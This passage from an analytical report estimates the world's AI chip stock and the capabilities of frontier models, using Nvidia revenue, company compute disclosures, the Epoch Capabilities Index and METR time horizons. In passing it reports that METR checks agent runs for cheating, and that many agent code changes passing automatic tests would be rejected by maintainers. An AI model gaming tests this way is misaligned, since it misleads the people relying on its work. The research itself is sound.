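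These figures allow a rough estimate of the stock at the end of September 2026. If 10 million H100e were sold in 2025 and quarterly sales kept growing at 2.5 times a year, about 16 million more were sold in the first nine months of 2026. Adding these to the 20 million in stock at the end of 2025 gives about 36 million. But 10 million is a minimum for 2025 sales. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, the stock tripled in 2025, which implies sales of about 13 million that year and a stock of about 42 million by September 2026. The range of 36–42 million doesn't include any error in the 20 million figure.

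### Nvidia's newest quarter

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion on 17 November 2026, for the quarter ending 25 October. Data centers brought in $107.6 billion, or 93%. To carry the chip estimate forward, one can apply the middle of Epoch's usual compute share (82.5%) and take off 3% for software and cloud services:

$$107.6 \times 0.825 \times 0.97 \approx \$86.1 \text{ billion}$$

Dividing by the price range for the GB300 gives the number of chips.

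| Average price | Chips sold | Capacity at 2.53 H100e each |
|---|---|---|
| $38,000 | 2.27 million | 5.7 million H100e |
| $43,000 | 2.00 million | 5.1 million H100e |
| $49,000 | 1.76 million | 4.4 million H100e |

The estimated number of chips varies by about half a million across the price range, but changing the compute share from 80% to 85% changes it by only about 6%. The revenue surprise also had less effect than the price. In August Nvidia forecast revenue of $108.0 billion, give or take 2%, and the result was $7.8 billion higher. At $43,000 a chip, that difference adds about 135,000 chips to the estimate.

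The price range is also a year old and does not cover Rubin. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Vera Rubin systems brought in $20 billion during the quarter. If a Rubin chip costs twice as much as a GB300, the middle estimate falls from 2.0 million to about 1.8 million chips. Capacity would probably still rise, because new generations tend to provide more computing per dollar. A GB300 at $43,000 costs about $17,000 per H100e, while an H100 cost about $26,000 in 2025.

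Google's chips provide a rough check on the growth calculation above, which implied between 6.8 and 9 million H100e for the third quarter of 2026. Epoch estimates that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs that quarter. Adding Nvidia's 5 million gives about 7 million, not counting Amazon, AMD and the Chinese designers, so the two estimates roughly agree.

Nvidia expects revenue of $130 billion for the current quarter, 12% more than in the previous quarter. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) notes that the current quarter has an extra week. Scaled to the usual 13 weeks, the forecast is about $121 billion, or 4% growth.

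### From chips sold to chips in use

Epoch AI assumes that chips start running in a data center 1.5 to 6 months after they appear in Nvidia's accounts. This lag has a large effect because the stock is growing so fast. Epoch's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Google owned about 5.0 million H100e at the end of 2025 but had only 3.4 million running.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned about 71% of global AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Other companies use much of this capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits rented chips to the cloud company rather than the customer, so its figures show OpenAI and Anthropic owning almost none.

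Retired, smuggled and idle chips affect each count differently:

| Count | Retired chips | Smuggled chips | Idle chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold | Included | Included | Includes chips awaiting installation, but not designers' unsold inventory |
| Owned | Included | In the world total, but under the wrong owner | Same as for chips sold |
| Installed | Included if the estimate starts from sales, excluded if it starts from current power | Missed by site-by-site counts if nobody finds the site | Includes chips that are switched on but have no work |
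| Used | Same as for chips installed | Missing if the user hides them | Includes capacity that a company rents but leaves idle |

Chip retirement has little effect on the world total so far. Epoch's earlier growth rate implies that all the chips sold before 2024 amounted to roughly 1.8 million H100e, so scrapping all of them would lower a total of 36–42 million by about 5%. Smuggling matters much more for national figures, because Epoch's estimate for China leaves out smuggled chips.

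### OpenAI by two routes

OpenAI has disclosed that its computing capacity was 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 and about 1.9 gigawatts a year later. To convert this into computing power, Epoch needs to know which chips OpenAI uses, because a gigawatt of H100s provides about 690,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) and a gigawatt of GB200s about 1.2 million. Epoch assumes that the mix of chips OpenAI added each year matched Nvidia's sales mix, after allowing for the lag between sale and installation. A longer lag means that fewer of the chips added in 2025 were Blackwells, such as the GB200, so the same power provides less computing. Epoch also allows a 10% chance that the disclosed gigawatts include cooling and other overheads.

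The second route starts from OpenAI's spending on cloud computing, which was reportedly $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch converts these totals into annual spending rates at each year-end, then divides these rates by the price of renting one H100e for an hour and by the 8,760 hours in a year.

| | From power (90% interval) | From spending (90% interval) | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
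| End of 2024 | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | 506,000 (297,000–773,000) | 412,000 |
| End of 2025 | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | 1.64 million (1.14–2.41 million) | 1.70 million |
| Growth in 2025 | 4.5 times | 3.2 times | 4.1 times |

Epoch relies on the power-based estimate and does not combine it with the spending-based one, which requires more assumptions. The last column combines the two, weighting them as the Kalman filter would and assuming that their errors are independent. The power-based estimate gets about two-thirds of the weight for 2025 and three-quarters for 2024.

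The close match at the end of 2025 is partly luck. With intervals this wide, two sound methods would often differ by 20% or 30%, as they do for 2024. The 2024 gap also has a large effect on the growth rate, so the agreement on OpenAI's latest size does little to establish how fast it is expanding.

### Anthropic, where the evidence conflicts

Anthropic has not published a comparable power figure. Epoch's main evidence is a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, roughly 75% of OpenAI's capacity. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing that year, about 42% as much as OpenAI.

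OpenAI is a rival and so a poor source on Anthropic, but bias doesn't easily explain the gap. OpenAI had a reason to make Anthropic look small to its own investors, yet its memo gives the higher of the two figures. Epoch suggests other explanations. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, which would raise its year-end power more than its annual bill. It also relies heavily on Amazon's and Google's chips, which are cheaper than Nvidia's. Differences in accounting may also contribute.

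The first two explanations can close much of the gap. If Anthropic's spending grew smoothly from $2.5 billion in 2024 to $6.8 billion in 2025, it was running at about $10.8 billion a year by the end of 2025. Epoch's figures for long contracts that year imply $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour. At those prices, Anthropic could rent

$$\frac{10.8 \text{ billion}}{1.30 \times 8760} \approx 950{,}000 \text{ H100e}$$

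or about 770,000 at the higher price. Epoch's own estimate, from power, is 1.19 million, with an interval of 842,000 to 1.72 million. The two would match at about $1.04 an hour, which is low but possible for a fleet that probably consists largely of Amazon's chips.

Two data centers that Amazon built in Indiana and Mississippi offer a partial check. Epoch estimates that they gave Anthropic 500,000 to 700,000 H100e. Anthropic also rents Nvidia and Google chips, so this is only a lower bound on its total.

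Anthropic has grown a great deal since then. Epoch estimates that it spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At $1.04 to $1.60 per H100e per hour, that would rent roughly 3 to 4.5 million H100e for the quarter, but rental prices may have changed and some of the money went to things other than renting chips.

Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab use their parent companies' chips, so there is no compute bill from which to estimate their usage. Epoch has to guess how much the parents allocate to them. Its estimates are 1.58 million H100e for DeepMind (1.01 to 2.55 million) and 1.0 million for Meta's lab (0.6 to 1.6 million). Adding OpenAI and Anthropic brings the total to about 5.5 million at the end of 2025. This is 28% of the 20 million sold by then, but closer to 38% of those running if other buyers took about as long to install their chips as Google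 and Meta did.

### Counting data centers from outside

Large data centers are hard to hide because satellite images show their buildings and cooling equipment, and permits can reveal their planned power supply. An analyst can use this evidence to estimate a site's power, then convert that to a number of chips, as in the OpenAI calculation. This method doesn't depend on chip prices, and it estimates installed chips rather than chips sold.

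Using satellite data and Amazon's statements, Epoch estimated that the Indiana site had about 714,000 Trainium2 chips in late December 2025. Amazon had confirmed nearly 500,000 in October and planned to reach a million by the end of the year. Epoch's interval runs from 500,000 to a million, so the images could not show whether Amazon had met its target.

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites in September 2026 that held an estimated 44% of global AI computing capacity, so adding up known sites gives a minimum for the world total. A site's name can also mislead about who uses it. For example, Epoch AI lists Colossus 1, a data center in Tennessee, as owned by SpaceXAI and used by Anthropic.

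Data on individual sites are especially useful in China, where companies disclose less. In November 2026 Ben Cottier of Epoch estimated that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest. The site uses Huawei's Ascend chips, so the estimate is some evidence of how much computing capacity Huawei can assemble in one place. It is much weaker evidence of China's total, which also includes imported and smuggled Nvidia chips and many smaller sites.

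## Estimating how capable the best AI models are now

Nobody can observe an AI model's capability directly, so every estimate comes from indicators. Most of these are benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Benchmark data has gaps much like the jagged edge in GDP data, because a new model has few scores when it comes out and old models rarely have any on the newest benchmarks. Benchmarks also saturate, which means that once the best models get nearly everything right, their scores no longer show which is better. Companies keep some of their strongest models unreleased, so public scores describe at most the best released model.

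Two scales are widely used. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score for each model. The time horizon, from the research nonprofit METR, measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete.

### The model behind the ECI

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, assume that a single number can describe each model's capability. They predict the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

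$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ sets how steeply scores rise with capability. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. The S-shaped function $\sigma$ keeps every score between 0% and 100%.

They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about 19% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. They fitted the equation by least squares, which finds the parameter values that minimize the total squared gap between predicted and actual scores, and added a mild penalty on large parameter values.

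The scores alone do not determine the scale. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving every slope. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 2.65. *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains that the published index uses different units, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

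The equation also shows why a saturated benchmark is a poor indicator. On a hypothetical benchmark with a slope of 4, a rise in a model's score from 50% to 52% implies a capability gain of 0.02, while a rise from 97% to 99% implies a gain of 0.28. The larger gain equals about half a year of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues found for the best models (0.55 a year), but a few badly written questions could account for those two percentage points.

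The ECI is similar to a dynamic factor model in that it infers a hidden quantity from whatever data are available, and its slope $\alpha_b$ is roughly equivalent to a loading. But it isn't a dynamic model, because it has no equation for change over time. The fit doesn't use release dates either, so the steady rise in capability that Ho and colleagues report is a result of the fit rather than an assumption. The drawback is that the ECI can't give an estimate for an AI model without scores, whereas a GDP model can still produce one from last month's factors.

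Once a model has scores on some benchmarks, the equation can estimate its scores on others. The fit is fairly good for benchmarks where more than 40 models have scores, with an average $R^2$ of 0.81 (1 would mean perfect predictions). Some of the errors follow a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. A Claude model's missing coding score is therefore probably a little higher than the equation predicts.

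### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with people. It pays professionals to attempt each task, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. AI agents then attempt the same tasks. For each model $j$, METR fits a curve for the probability $p$ of success on a task of length $t$:

$$\ln\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)} = a_j - k_j \log_2 t$$

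The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the right-hand side is zero, $t = 2^{a_j/k_j}$. With invented values of $a_j = 7$ and $k_j = 1$, and time in minutes, the horizon is 128 minutes. The model would succeed 73% of the time on tasks half as long and 27% of the time on tasks twice as long.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success varies among tasks of that length rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length and always failed on another third.

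METR's results arrive late because testing a model takes at least one to two weeks, and publication can take much longer. METR has to find a setup in which the model performs as well as it can, run each task six times, restart runs when the software breaks, and have several people check for cheating. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 had all been released but had no published time horizon.

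### Filling in a missing horizon

A model may have enough benchmark scores for a capability estimate before METR has measured it. Ho and colleagues fitted a line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models that had both, and checked it on the rest. The $R^2$ was 0.85, against a median of 0.62 for individual benchmarks. Of the methods used for GDP, this is closest to a bridge equation, with a quick indicator standing in for a slow target. For GPT-5 it gives

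$$\exp(3.69 \times 2.65 - 4.58) \approx 181 \text{ minutes}$$

METR measured 137 minutes, so the estimate is about 32% too high. An error of this size is fairly ordinary for this formula, because an error of only 0.1 in capability changes the horizon by 45%. The test is also lenient, since GPT-5 may have been one of the models used to fit the line.

Claude Opus 4.6, released half a year after GPT-5, provides a later test. If capability grew by 0.55 a year, the best model should have reached about 2.93 by then, which the formula converts to a time horizon of roughly 8 hours. METR estimated about 12 hours. But *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% interval for that estimate as 5.3 to 66 hours, so a wide range of predictions would have passed.

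Another approach is to refit the index with newer benchmarks, on which recent models do have scores, and give the strongest models more weight. One analyst tried this in February 2026 and found that adding data on a single model, Gemini 3.1, changed the results substantially. Each model near the frontier has a large effect on the line because there are so few of them.

### Carrying the trend forward

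If a model has no scores, its capability can only be estimated by extending the trend. Cotra did this in January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra suspected that progress had sped up and guessed 24 hours, with only a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. Five weeks later METR published the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, and by March Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative.

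The same method can bring METR's spring measurements up to date. In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours and a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Suppose that horizons have doubled every 3.6 months since the model appeared. Eight months later, the best model would be at

$$16 \times 2^{8/3.6} \approx 75 \text{ hours}$$

with an interval of 40 to 257 hours. The interval reflects only the uncertainty in the starting point. A doubling time of four months, the figure that Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives for the original plot, would lower the central estimate to 64 hours.

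The 75-hour horizon is extrapolated from a trend line and is not strictly a nowcast, because it uses no evidence from after the spring. It is also much longer than any of the tasks used to measure horizons. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a suite of 228 tasks, of which only 31 take people eight hours or more and the longest take about 30 hours. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours on this suite unreliable.

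METR's update of 20 November 2026 addresses part of this problem. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) supplements the time horizon with a new index, the MCI. The update also added tasks far longer than those in the old suite, and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, which supports the assumption behind the 75-hour estimate, though not necessarily the estimate itself.

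A model's long horizon on tasks that a computer can check is weak evidence that it can do work that requires judgement. One of METR's open-ended tasks was to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the models' designs useful. On another, scoring philosophical arguments, models did worse than people. METR's *Notes* had earlier reported that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code changes by recent agents that passed a popular benchmark's automatic tests.

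### Has progress sped up?

Any estimate of current capabilities depends on the answer. If horizons had started doubling every 1.8 months in the spring, twice the earlier pace, the calculation above would give about 350 hours instead of 75.

There is good evidence that progress accelerated once, in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the ECI began to rise 90% faster in April of that year, and that METR's time horizons began to grow 40% faster in October. Both dates are close to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Companies train these models heavily with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers.

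Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this more carefully on four measures: the ECI, METR's horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data and scored each on how well it predicted later models, then added one more model and repeated the process. On three of the measures, a separate straight line for reasoning models did best, with a slope two to three times that of the other models. On WeirdML V2, a single line for all models did best.

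WeirdML V2 may be the exception because it allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting on which companies have not concentrated their training. The three measures that sped up rely mainly on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. However, WeirdML V2 has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change could easily have gone undetected.

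The claim of a second acceleration, in late 2025, is based largely on data from one company. METR staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks and examined its scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025 the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

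Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Even the published scores can be interpreted in more than one way. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) replots them and finds that a one-time jump with the larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fits well.

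*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024 by a pseudonymous writer, offers an explanation for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. On the ordinary ECI, the 2024 acceleration was mostly OpenAI's, and Anthropic's models showed no sign of it. Anthropic's models had an acceleration of about the same size in late 2025. Each company may therefore have sped up once, when it began large-scale reinforcement learning. If so, Anthropic's recent pace reflects Anthropic catching up more than progress across the whole frontier, and 1.4 is the better guide for a nowcast of the best models, though it may also include some catching up.

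### Pretraining loss as an early indicator

In November 2026 OpenAI published a different kind of evidence, its pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. A company knows the loss before it finishes the model, so this is one of the few indicators that could reveal something about unreleased models.

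Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

Part of that may be a backlog. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then put two years of research into its next models at once. Spreading the drop over the whole period allows for this. The fitted lines fall by about 0.16 from February 2024 to November 2026, or 0.06 a year, which is still 2.7 times the earlier rate but much less than seven times.

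There are also doubts about the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of text and changed how it splits text into units between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can affect the loss. But that change came in 2024, so it would not by itself explain a break in 2026.

A bigger problem is that loss doesn't reflect anything done to a model after pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's own loss curve in December, makes this point about reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and OpenAI's later reasoning model o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

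In 2026, by contrast, the loss broke from its trend while the ECI and METR's MCI did not. METR researchers suggested on 5 December that this mismatch might arise because models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer outputs. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) stresses that this is only a hypothesis. Until someone tests it, there is no reliable way to convert a fall in loss into ECI points or hours, so the seven-fold figure should not go into a carry-forward like the one above.

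### Unequal units and shared errors

All these comparisons of pace assume that a step on the scale means the same amount of improvement everywhere on it. In *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, Lewis (2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. A degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at any temperature, but the improvement that an ECI point represents depends on modelling assumptions and may vary along the scale. A claim that progress is "twice as fast" could therefore be true on one scale and false on another, even if both rank the models in the same order.

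METR's time-horizon formula assumes that each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) instead estimated the relationship from METR's data, using 228 tasks and 26 models, and its curve predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's straight line did. Difficulty barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

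METR's plot still seems to track ability well, even where its labels in minutes and hours are off. Plotting estimated ability instead of task length gave a curve almost identical to METR's. The concern for a 75-hour estimate is that the rise in difficulty with task length might flatten or steepen again among longer tasks, and nobody can tell from the present task suite whether it does.

Agreement between scales is also weaker evidence than it appears. Lewis points out that the ECI and METR's horizons might both show the 2024 acceleration because of a common flaw in measurement. If two indicators have the same error variance $v$ and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their average is

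$$\frac{v(1+\rho)}{2}$$

Adding the second indicator halves the variance of the estimate if the two indicators' errors are independent, but reduces it by only a tenth if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. A high correlation is plausible because AI companies train their models for the kinds of tasks that benchmarks contain, though nobody has measured it.

These problems affect doubling times less than they affect the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, allowing for errors in the human completion times. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. If every horizon is too long by the same factor, the curve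 shifts up on a logarithmic scale, but its slope, which determines the doubling time, stays the same.

Applying a factor of 2.3 to the carry-forward would put the present horizon anywhere from about 33 to 170 hours, even if the growth rate were exactly right. The growth rate could also be biased. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and horizons would have grown faster than the plot shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.
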